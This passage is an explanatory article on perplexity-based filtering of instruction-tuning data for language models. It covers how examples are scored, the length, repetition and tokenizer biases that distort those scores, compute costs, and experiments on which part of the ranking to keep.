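# Perplexity-based filtering of instruction data and its known failure cases

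## Instruction tuning, perplexity and where the filter came from

Perplexity-based filtering is a way of choosing training data for a language model. Developers apply it to instruction data, which are pairs of a request and an answer used to train a model to follow requests. A language model scores each pair by how well it predicts the text. The developer then ranks the pairs by score and keeps only one part of the ranking. Scoring takes fairly little compute and no human reader, but researchers disagree about whether the predictable examples are the ones to keep.

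### Language models and instruction data

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use a very large body of raw text and adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

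Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model more like an assistant by training it further to reproduce the responses in a set of instruction-response pairs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made some of their pairs from wikiHow articles, using the title as the instruction and the body as the response. For the instruction "How to cook an omelette?", the response is the article's text, with the usual opening "This article" changed to "The following answer". The relative lengths of instruction and response vary a good deal. The wikiHow instructions average 12 tokens and their responses 1,811, while instructions from a collection of language-processing tasks average 236 tokens and their responses 92.

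Before training, developers wrap each instruction-response pair in a template with special markers for who is speaking, convert the result into tokens and record where the response begins, as Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*. The model receives the instruction as context, but only the response tokens count towards the error that training reduces. Otherwise the objective is the same as in pretraining, according to the definition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In current practice, fine-tuning is rarely the last step. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, puts it first of eight stages, before several rounds of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs), and describes it as setting the floor that those rounds build on.

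### Loss and perplexity

The error on a single token is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a text of N tokens, the average loss L and the perplexity PPL are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

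where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it, and the logarithm is the natural one.

Take a text of four tokens with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| third | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| fourth | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 4.16, so the average is 1.04, and the perplexity is e to the power 1.04, or 2.83. The model predicted this text about as well as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text in which every token had probability 1. Perplexity always rises when average loss rises, so ranking examples by either gives the same order, and papers on filtering use the two more or less interchangeably.

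Because the score is an average of logarithms, one very improbable token can change it a lot in a short text. If the first token above had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the perplexity would rise from 2.83 to about 13.4. It would be the same whether the improbable token was a typing error, a rare surname or the one informative word in the sentence.

The older and more common use of perplexity is to compare models by how well they predict the same text. A filter instead uses a single model, called the scoring model, to compare texts. Even in the older use, perplexity has limits for instruction following. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity on held-out data did not track the quality of the model's answers, so they chose among saved versions of the model by hand.

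### Why developers filter instruction data

Instruction pools, the collections from which a filter selects, contain a lot of poor material. Alpaca, an early pool of 52,002 pairs, took its responses from an OpenAI model, and *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) found many of them incorrect or irrelevant to the instruction. Later pools are better but still contain many poor examples. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label every example in two large open pools, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix with 0.94 million examples and SmolTalk with about 1.1 million. The model labelled about 10% of the instructions poor or very poor, for lack of context or clarity, even after the makers of the pools had run their own quality filters. Near-copies are a separate problem because they use up training time and make common kinds of example even more dominant. Qin and colleagues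 count rebalancing, with fewer easy and similar examples and more rare ones, among the main benefits they expect from selection. Developers of current models routinely do this work. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a scientific model, for example, mentions extensive filtering, cleaning and deduplication of its fine-tuning data.

Another reason to filter is to save money on training. In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data from the OpenOrca pool, using eight GPUs. Training on 90,000 randomly chosen examples took 1,350 minutes. Training on the 1,000 examples that scored best under their selection rule took 15 minutes and gave a lower loss on a separate test set, 0.958 against 1.010. However, scoring the pool to select those examples took another 150 minutes.

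That overhead is easy to overlook. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a developer has 100 units of computation and selection uses 20. A fair comparison then sets 80 units of training on the selected subset against 100 units on a random one, and the random subset may produce the better model. The paper cites experiments by Yin and Rush (2025), who counted scoring and training against a single compute budget. Perplexity scoring became worthwhile only when the target model (the one being trained) was about five times the size of the scoring model. Yin and Rush extrapolated that ratio from smaller models, so it is a rough guide. Testing filters by training on their selections takes even more computation. *MetaCurate* (2026) puts the cost of testing three filters this way at about $659, for 110.2 hours on a current Nvidia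 GPU, which helps explain the appeal of a score that needs only one pass of a small model.

The third reason, and probably the one that did most to start the field, is that small curated sets have sometimes matched large ones. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on the 1,000 pairs in the LIMA set and asked people to compare its answers with those of the same base model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Over 300 test prompts, people tended to prefer the LIMA model's answers. Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly settles the format and style of its answers. If so, a few good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

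People have since drawn stronger conclusions from this result than it supports. Preference votes reward style, and *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes a model tuned on the LIMA data that got many school mathematics problems wrong but still won more votes from a GPT-4o judge than a model tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. Small sets may also do well for reasons unrelated to curation. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 128 passes over 400 long worked solutions and compared it with the same model trained for one pass over 51,200. The model trained on 400 scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard mathematics and science questions. The 400 solutions were chosen at random and both runs made the same number of updates, so the gain came from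 repetition, and using the smaller set saved no computation.

Better-controlled comparisons still favour some filtering, by smaller margins. Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 Alpaca pairs that ChatGPT had rated highest. This cut fine-tuning time from 80 minutes to 14, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of models trained on the full pool or on 9,000 random pairs. The full pool still gave higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With the smaller of their two models, the scores were 40.86 for the full pool and 38.78 for the filtered set. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a similar trade-off at current scale. About 1.145 million strictly filtered examples gave an average of 68.83 over six benchmarks, against 67.98 for about 1.833 million under a looser filter, but the score on competition mathematics problems dropped by two points. Djuhera and colleagues found that selecting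 by quality ratings alone hurt coding performance, and their final mixture also took account of task type. None of these filters used perplexity, so the results show that filtering can help but not whether perplexity is a good way to do it.

### From web pages to instruction pairs

Perplexity filtering began as a way of cleaning web text for pretraining. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of the web. One snapshot holds about three billion pages, and repeated paragraphs make up 70% of the text. *CCNet* removed the repeats, sorted the pages by language, and then used perplexity to separate prose from junk. C4, another web dataset from the same year, relied on hand-written rules and a list of bad words, according to *SWEb* (2024). *CCNet* trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages.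 These were 5-gram models, which predict a token from the four before it and run very fast. The model for each language scored the paragraphs of every page in that language, with lower perplexity taken to mean that the page was closer to Wikipedia. *CCNet* then split each language into three equal parts by score, called head, middle and tail.

Wenzek and colleagues tested the split by training word vectors, numerical representations of word meaning, on each part. On English analogy questions, vectors from the head scored 77.9, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. Polish showed the same order with smaller gaps. Journalism and other well-written text was concentrated in the head. The tail held pages of bare keywords, but also valid writing whose vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums. For that reason, Wenzek and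 colleagues dropped nothing on the basis of the score. *CCMatrix* (2019), a project to mine the web for translated sentences, did use it as a filter and kept only documents with low perplexity. RedPajama v2 later applied the CCNet pipeline to more snapshots and left the cut-off to its users.

Doubts about the practice also came early. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, noted an earlier finding that models trained on a perplexity-filtered crawl did worse on certain tasks than models trained on the unfiltered crawl. Gao's own experiment used a simple classifier that picks out pages resembling a trusted collection, and varied how much data it discarded while keeping the final training set the same size. As the filter grew stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical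 regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. The classifier's score was a proxy for quality, and the strictest filters were selecting for surface resemblance to the trusted collection.

Researchers began applying the idea to instruction data around 2023, with little success at first. Cao and colleagues included the perplexity of the response among nine indicators that might predict the value of a set of examples. They fine-tuned 129 models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results. Their final formula used a reward model's score and three automatic ratings of the response, for naturalness, coherence and understandability, but not perplexity. A month later Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, started with the average loss of the response given its instruction. They argued that a high loss had been a fair sign of difficulty when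 fine-tuning had to supply knowledge as well as the habit of following instructions. With large pretrained models it might only mean that the response was unusual text, so they divided it by the loss of the same response without the instruction. By 2025 the filter was standard enough that *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) listed perplexity first among ways to select individual training examples.

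### Two readings of a low score

The meaning of a low perplexity score changed when filtering moved from web pages to instruction data. CCNet scored pages with a model trained only on Wikipedia, so low perplexity meant that a page resembled text people had already judged to be good. For instruction data, the scoring model is often the base model that the developer is about to fine-tune. Low perplexity then means that the response resembles what this model would already predict, which can count for or against the response.

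Low perplexity can be interpreted favourably, as a sign of clean, fluent text that the model can learn easily. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes lower perplexity as reflecting a better grasp of the underlying language. The superficial alignment hypothesis gives this interpretation some support. If fine-tuning only has to bring out what the model already knows, responses close to its existing predictions should do that while changing the model least, and high perplexity would indicate garbled text, wrong answers or responses that belong to a different instruction.

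The opposite reading is that a predictable response leaves the model nothing to learn. In standard training, each token pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to one minus its probability, so a token at 0.99 gives a push of 0.01 and a token at 0.25 gives 0.75. *PPL-Factory* (2026) accordingly treats high-loss examples as hard to learn and as carrying a surprising signal. *InstructDiff* (2026) labels the two ends of the ranking easiest and hardest for the base model. *TailSFT* (2026) applies the idea during training. It records the base model's loss on every example beforehand, then at each step leaves out a fraction of the examples that the model already fits.

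Each reading holds for some examples. A correct answer in plain prose can score as low as a stock refusal repeated ten thousand times in the pool, and a difficult proof can score as high as a page of broken characters. One compromise is to remove both ends of the ranking. On pretraining text, *When Less is More* (2023) found that keeping the middle beat random pruning.

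## How a training example is given a perplexity score

The same short computation produces the scores, whichever part of the ranking a developer keeps. The developer still has to make several choices, such as which tokens to count and which model to use, and these can change the ranking considerably.

### From pair to score

To score the instruction "Name the capital of Australia" with the response "Canberra," the developer first puts the pair into a template, as for training. In ChatML, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as the most widely used template, each turn has an opening marker, the speaker's role, the text, and a closing marker. The scoring model then processes the whole sequence in one forward pass, a run of the network that leaves its parameters unchanged. The model does not have to generate anything, because the response is already there. At each position,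 the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows.

Next, the program masks the instruction, as fine-tuning does: it averages the losses of the response tokens only and takes the exponential. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, write the resulting response perplexity as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})\right)$$

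where x is the instruction in its template, y is the response and N is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose that "Canberra" is a single token with probability 0.05, since the model gives more weight to openings such as "The", and that the full stop has probability 0.9. The two losses are 3.00 and 0.11, their average is 1.55, and the response perplexity is 4.7. The developer repeats this for every pair and sorts the pool by the results.

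A filter can also skip the masking and score the whole text, as filters for web pages do. The result is then an average over instruction and response together, weighted by their lengths, and the two methods can rank the same pairs in opposite orders:

| Pair | Instruction: tokens, average loss | Response: tokens, average loss | Response perplexity | Whole-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 3.0 | 100, 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
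| B | 300, 0.8 | 30, 1.5 | 4.48 | 2.37 |

Pair B has a much less predictable response than pair A, but its long, easy instruction makes the whole text look more predictable. Real pools contain both prompt-heavy and response-heavy data. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, combined four instruction datasets. In one of them, FLAN V2, the average prompt has 356 tokens and the average response 31, so a whole-text score would depend almost entirely on the prompt. In another, Open Assistant 1, the averages are 35 and 213. The opening of the text also adds noise, because the model has little context there. For this reason, *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses perplexity to detect false statements, excludes up to five tokens at the start of each question from its baseline. Response perplexity better matches supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same mask.

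### Choosing the scoring model

The most direct choice of scoring model is the base model that the developer is about to fine-tune. Its score measures how much probability that model already gives to the response. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project to train code-completion models, scores its data this way. The same sample can have different perplexities under different base models, so the project builds a separate filtered dataset for each model family. The drawback is the compute needed for a large model to process every example in the pool, including those the filter will discard.

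Scoring with a much smaller reference model takes less compute. Li and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to select data for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A small model's score is closer to a measure of how ordinary the text is. If a response states a fact that the large model has learned and the small one has not, the small model gives the response a high perplexity even though the large model has little to learn from it.

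Some developers train the small model specifically to score data. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*, did this for pretraining data. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on about 12% of their corpus, stopping when its loss had nearly levelled off, then used it to score data for a model of the same size and for one with 345 million parameters. They interpret average loss as a measure of how much space the text would take up after ideal compression using the model's predictions. Redundant text compresses well, so it gets a low score.

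Text can even be filtered without a model. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) filtered pretraining documents by the mean and spread of their tokens' frequencies in the corpus. This took less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity filtering and gave the best average over 20 benchmarks. The result suggests that, at least on web text, much of what perplexity measures is how common the words are. It may not carry over to instruction data, because token frequencies cannot show whether a response fits its instruction.

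Yin and Rush first fine-tuned a model on a few examples of the target task, then measured the perplexity of each example in the pool under that model. They used 285 examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH (a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks) and 50 for IFEval (a test of following instructions). The resulting score reflects both an example's relevance to the task and how easy it is to predict in general. Each new task requires another round of fine-tuning and scoring, whereas a base model's scores can be reused across tasks.

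### Length

The "Canberra." response had a perplexity of 4.7. A 100-token answer that opens with a token of the same probability, 0.05, and continues with 99 tokens at 0.8 each has a perplexity of 1.29. Each of its later tokens is less predictable than the full stop in the short answer, but its perplexity is lower because the improbable opening is one of 100 tokens in the average instead of one of two.

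The size of the effect also depends on whether the program counts the end-of-response marker. If that marker has a probability of 0.1 in both cases, counting it raises the short answer's perplexity from 4.7 to 6.1 and the long answer's from 1.29 to 1.31.

In real data, short responses also tend to have higher and more varied perplexities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared responses of different lengths in Dolly, a human-written instruction dataset. The 1,000 shortest, with 4 to 9 tokens, had average losses from 2 to 12, which correspond to perplexities from about 7 to more than 160,000. For groups with 40 to 49 and 173 to 321 tokens, the losses were mostly between 1 and 4, or perplexities from about 3 to 55. In short responses, both the first token and the closing marker had high losses. A response can begin in many ways, so no single opening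 has a high probability. The closing marker probably had a high loss because most responses in the training data are longer.

High-perplexity selection therefore tends to collect short answers and low-perplexity selection long ones, whatever their content. In a mixed pool like Yin and Rush's, the filter could select examples more by source dataset than by quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the same tendency in uniformly high-quality text. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, they used a larger version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured". Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only beyond 100 tokens. They also split passages in two. The two sentences in a passage about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6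 together, because the first sentence gives the model context for the second.

A similar problem occurs within long worked solutions. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems from four models and scored them with a base model of 4 billion parameters. The first token of each reasoning step tended to be improbable, since a solution can branch there. An 8-token step had an average loss of 2.15, while a 67-token step that began with almost the same words averaged 0.41. Low-perplexity selection therefore favoured solutions with long steps. The selected solutions were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with about 15,400 for the rest, although among solutions by any one model, longer ones had lower average loss. The model with the longest steps had lower losses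 than the other three at every solution length, so filtering the mixture mostly selected that model's solutions.

Wang, Miao and colleagues tested two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses a linear regression to estimate how much the average log-probability changes with the share of first tokens in a solution, then subtracts that effect. Both brought the step lengths of selected and unselected solutions much closer together. Corrections like these help only with the bias they target, which a developer has to know about first.

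### Repetition, templates and tokenizers

Repetition lowers perplexity because language models readily continue a pattern that is already in the context. Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia passages, which had an average perplexity of 412. One repeat lowered the average to 35.7, and twelve lowered it to 4.84. With three or more repeats, no passage had a higher perplexity than its original. Repeating only the final token once raised perplexity for about 70% of the passages, even though the average still fell. A few passages with very high scores dominate these averages, so the share of passages whose perplexity rose or fell is a safer guide. A response stuck in a loop, a common fault in machine-written data, can therefore look like one of the cleanest examples in the pool.

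The model scores each example separately, so a response that appears ten thousand times in the pool gets the same score as it would if it appeared once. Its copies are ranked next to each other, and a filter usually keeps or drops them all.

The template matters because it is part of the context for every response token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model normally receives plain text to continue. The model may have seen little text in the template's format, so some of the loss, especially on the first response token and the closing marker, may reflect unfamiliar formatting. This affects short responses most. Small differences in the text can also change the score. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing the last punctuation mark from each passage raised average perplexity from 169 to 280. If one source in a pool ends its answers with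 a full stop and another does not, the filter will partly sort the pool by source.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also distort perplexity scores. A word with a probability of 0.01 in its context has a perplexity of 100 if it is a single token. If the tokenizer cuts it into three tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.01, its perplexity is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6. The model predicts the word equally well in both cases, but the loss is averaged over three tokens instead of one. Tokenizers often cut rare names, program code and languages that were scarce in their training data into many tokens, so the scores for such text are not strictly comparable with those of common English words.

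Comparing scores from different models is harder still. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which might be 32,000 with one tokenizer and 128,000 with another. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this does not fully solve the problem. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models get their best score at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A filter with one scoring model avoids this comparison, but a cut-off such as "drop everything above a perplexity of 50" cannot be reused with a different scoring model, and only the rankings are worth comparing.

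### How far small and large models agree

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues tested whether several small models rank training examples in the same order as LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They ranked the examples by response perplexity and by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score from their earlier work that divides a response's perplexity given its instruction by its perplexity without the instruction. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how many of the highest-IFD examples each small model had in common with LLaMA2-7B. The table gives the results for the smallest model they tried and for the one that agreed best with LLaMA2-7B.

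| Data pool | Scoring model | Correlation, perplexity | Correlation, IFD | Overlap, top 5% by IFD | Overlap, top 15% by IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca | GPT-NEO (1.3 billion) | 0.846 | 0.802 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-2 | 0.730 | 0.788 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-NEO | 0.842 | 0.876 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| WizardLM 70k | GPT-2 | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
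| WizardLM 70k | GPT-NEO | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Li and colleagues read these figures as strong agreement, and suggest that small and large models agree because they train on similar text. The overlaps are far above chance, since two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their examples. Still, on Alpaca, 72% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% by IFD were not in LLaMA2-7B's top 5%. There are no overlap figures for selection by plain perplexity.

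A high correlation is compatible with a small overlap because the correlation covers the whole pool while the selection takes only a thin slice from one end. For n examples, with d the difference between an example's two ranks, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For a large pool of n examples, rearranging this gives a typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank of n times the square root of (1 − ρ)/6. With the IFD correlation of 0.679, that is 23% of the pool, or about 12,000 places among Alpaca's 52,002 examples. The top 5% spans only 2,600 places, so an example can easily drop out of it without lowering the overall correlation much. Even if the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, this correlation would give an overlap of only about 0.39.

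The two measures can even move in opposite directions. On Alpaca-GPT4, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had a higher IFD correlation with LLaMA2-7B than the smallest GPT-2 did (0.818 vs. 0.788), but a lower overlap in the top 5% (0.18 vs. 0.24).

The models' rankings agree more on kinds of task than on individual examples. On Alpaca, requests to write a story were the most common type in the top 5% by IFD for both GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, with 117 and 119 examples respectively. Requests to rewrite a sentence were the most common in the bottom 5%, with 124 and 140. This broad agreement is enough to produce a high correlation, and it may be enough for a filter too if examples of the same kind are roughly interchangeable. But if the selection's value depends on particular examples, the small model misses most of them.

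Work on pretraining data gives some sense of how much agreement a developer needs, although it compares other things. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) ranks whole data mixtures by training small models on them and checks the order against that of large models. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation stayed below 0.75, which the paper calls poor consistency that can lead to bad choices of data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It uses small models to estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions, then uses those estimates to choose data for a 760-million-parameter model. The benefit held as the small model's training compute was reduced to about a quarter of the large model's, but the gap between GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model is far larger. A correlation of 0.73 therefore does not settle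 whether a small scoring model is good enough, and a developer has to train on its selections to find out.

### What scoring costs

The estimate that perplexity selection pays only at a size ratio of about five to one comes from Yin and Rush, who trained more than 600 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Their pool held about 270,000 examples and 95.7 million tokens, and the subsets ranged from 2.5% of it to the whole. They compared random selection with four methods:

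- BM25, a classic search formula, scores an example by the words it shares with examples of the target task.
- Embed turns texts into vectors with a small model and compares them with the target examples.
- PPL uses the perplexity score described above, from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Yin and Rush kept the middle of its ranking for MMLU and the highest scores for BBH.
- LESS compares the parameter changes that an example would cause in training with those that the target examples would cause.

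The next table lists their estimates of how many arithmetic operations each method requires. With their figures for training operations per token, we can also express each estimate as a share of one training pass over the whole pool.

| Method | Operations to score the pool | Share of a training pass, 7B model | Share of a training pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
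| Embed | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| PPL | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 17% |

Scoring an example by perplexity takes about a third of the compute of training on it once, if the scoring model is the same size as the target model being trained. Scoring needs only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass to work out the parameter changes, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If the target model is r times the size of the scoring model, the fraction is roughly 1/(3r).

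To justify the computation spent on scoring, the selected examples have to produce a better model than a random sample would with the same total computation. Suppose a developer keeps 5% of the pool. If the scoring and target models are the same size, scoring the pool and training on the selection together use as much computation as training on a random 38% of the pool. The equivalent random sample falls to 12% of the pool if the target model is five times as large as the scoring model, and to 8% if it is ten times as large.

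The training runs fit this arithmetic. For equal numbers of training examples, PPL and LESS gave better models than BM25 and Embed. When Yin and Rush also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and Embed did better for target models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. PPL and LESS did better only at 70 billion, once the training subset exceeded about 5% of the pool.

To estimate the turning point, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

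$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|D|)}\right)$$

Here P(k) is performance after training on k examples, P₀ is performance before fine-tuning, and P̄ is the highest performance that fine-tuning can reach. C(k) is the total compute used for selection and training, C(|D|) is the compute needed to train on the whole pool, and λ measures how quickly a method's performance rises with compute. They fitted the curves to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs, then lowered the compute for selection relative to training until each compute-heavy method matched the best results at the same budget. Perplexity did so at a target model size of about 35 billion parameters, which gives the ratio of five. For LESS, the ratio was about ten.

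Yin and Rush tested target models about one, two and ten times the size of the scoring model. In their runs, perplexity selection was not worth the compute at a ratio of two but was at ten. They tested no ratios in between, so the figure of five depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The break-even ratio also depends on the training plan. Yin and Rush trained for a single pass over each subset. A developer who makes three passes uses three times as much compute for training but the same amount for scoring, so selection could be worthwhile at a lower ratio. Reusing one set of base-model scores for several training runs could also lower the break-even ratio.

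Yin and Rush always used a scoring model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-2, with 124 million, would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to score their pool, fewer than Embed needs. A 7-billion-parameter target model would be 56 times the size of GPT-2. In the *Superfiltering* experiments, filtering Alpaca by IFD took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B. Using a scoring model as small as GPT-2 removes most of the compute problem, but the five-to-one estimate assumes selections as good as those of a 7-billion-parameter scoring model. When Li and colleagues trained models on the selections from GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, the model trained on LLaMA2-7B's selections gave better answers.

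## Whether to keep the low, middle or high part of the ranking

After ranking the pool, some researchers have trained on the examples with the lowest scores, others on the middle or the highest, and some have removed only the two ends. Each of the three parts has performed best in at least one published experiment, and random selection has beaten each of them in others.

### The rules and their typical errors

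Low-perplexity selection is meant to keep clean text that is easy to learn from. It removes most garbled or mismatched responses, but it tends to keep repetitive text and material the model has already learned.

High-perplexity selection is meant to find the examples that will change the model most, but errors also have high perplexity. If a training example says that 7 × 8 = 54, a good model assigns that answer a low probability because it has already learned that the product is 56. The filter then ranks the example among the most informative, and training on it teaches the model a mistake.

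Keeping the middle avoids the worst problems of both ends, but it requires hand-set cut-offs, which differ between papers. *When Less is More* centres the band on the median, so keeping 30% means keeping the 35th to the 65th percentile. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* uses the 30th to the 60th. The band also moves when the rest of the pool changes. In a pool of 1,000 examples, the middle 10% are those ranked 451 to 550. After adding 500 copies of an easily predicted refusal, the middle 10% are the examples that used to rank 176 to 325. The new selection shares no examples with the old one, although no example's score has changed.

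Cutting both tails is the mildest rule. *SynthCoder* drops the 5% of its code-completion examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest, on the grounds that the base model can probably produce the low end without further training and that the high end contains more errors. A fixed percentage does not adjust to the amount of junk in the pool. If 12% of a pool is junk, all with very high perplexity, cutting the top 5% leaves more than half of the junk in. If only 1% is junk, four-fifths of the examples that cut removes are sound. The ablations *SynthCoder* describes (experiments that remove one component at a time) test its other components, so they do not show whether the 5% cuts helped.

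Which part of the ranking to keep matters most when a developer keeps only a small share of the data. The lowest 10% and highest 10% of a ranking don't overlap at all, whereas the lowest 90% and highest 90% share 80% of the pool.

### What pretraining experiments found

Researchers first compared the low, middle and high parts of the ranking on pretraining data. *When Less is More* used 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed rule-based filters. It scored the text with models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, then trained new 124-million-parameter models on the low, middle or high 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. It judged the new models by their perplexity on held-out text from the same crawl.

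The middle part of the ranking gave the best models and the lowest-perplexity part gave the worst. Its results got worse as the scoring model got larger. With the 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These improvements are small, but they came from much less text. The middle part also beat random selection for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

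Two features of the experiment make it a poor guide to instruction data. First, each 124-million-parameter model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, whatever the size of its subset. That is about 4.4 passes over the full pool but about 15 over a 30% subset, so models trained on the low part saw the same predictable text repeatedly. Second, the test measured how well models predicted ordinary web text, which training on a narrow selection is bound to make harder. When the researchers fine-tuned some of the models on six language-understanding tasks, no pruning method was best on all of them.

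Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, then tested whether a small model could do the scoring and whether the make-up of the dataset mattered. The best part of the ranking to keep varied from one dataset to another, so even in pretraining, the finding that the middle is best did not hold as a general rule. According to the 2025 conference version, scoring with a 125-million-parameter model raised the average benchmark result of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 2.04 points and let it match the baseline in up to 1.45 times fewer training steps.

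### Lower perplexity across whole datasets

For instruction data, the largest body of evidence seems to favour low perplexity instead. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) started 1,070 fine-tuning runs, of which 1,059 finished, on twelve base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were built mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. The ten training datasets were all in English: three of general requests, two of programming, two of mathematics, and three from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks.

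Most runs used 1,000 randomly chosen examples from one dataset. Harada and colleagues tested the resulting models on twelve benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, exams and instruction following. They report mainly on ten of the base models, because they could not evaluate the other two under the same conditions.

For many of the models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than average example length or similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark. The correlation between that similarity and the gains was only 0.112 and not statistically significant. Harada and colleagues suggest that a low-perplexity dataset requires little new learning or unlearning. Alpaca and UltraChat, two machine-written sets of general requests, helped on most benchmarks, while the FLAN sets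 lowered most scores. The curated LIMA set did worse than Alpaca and UltraChat.

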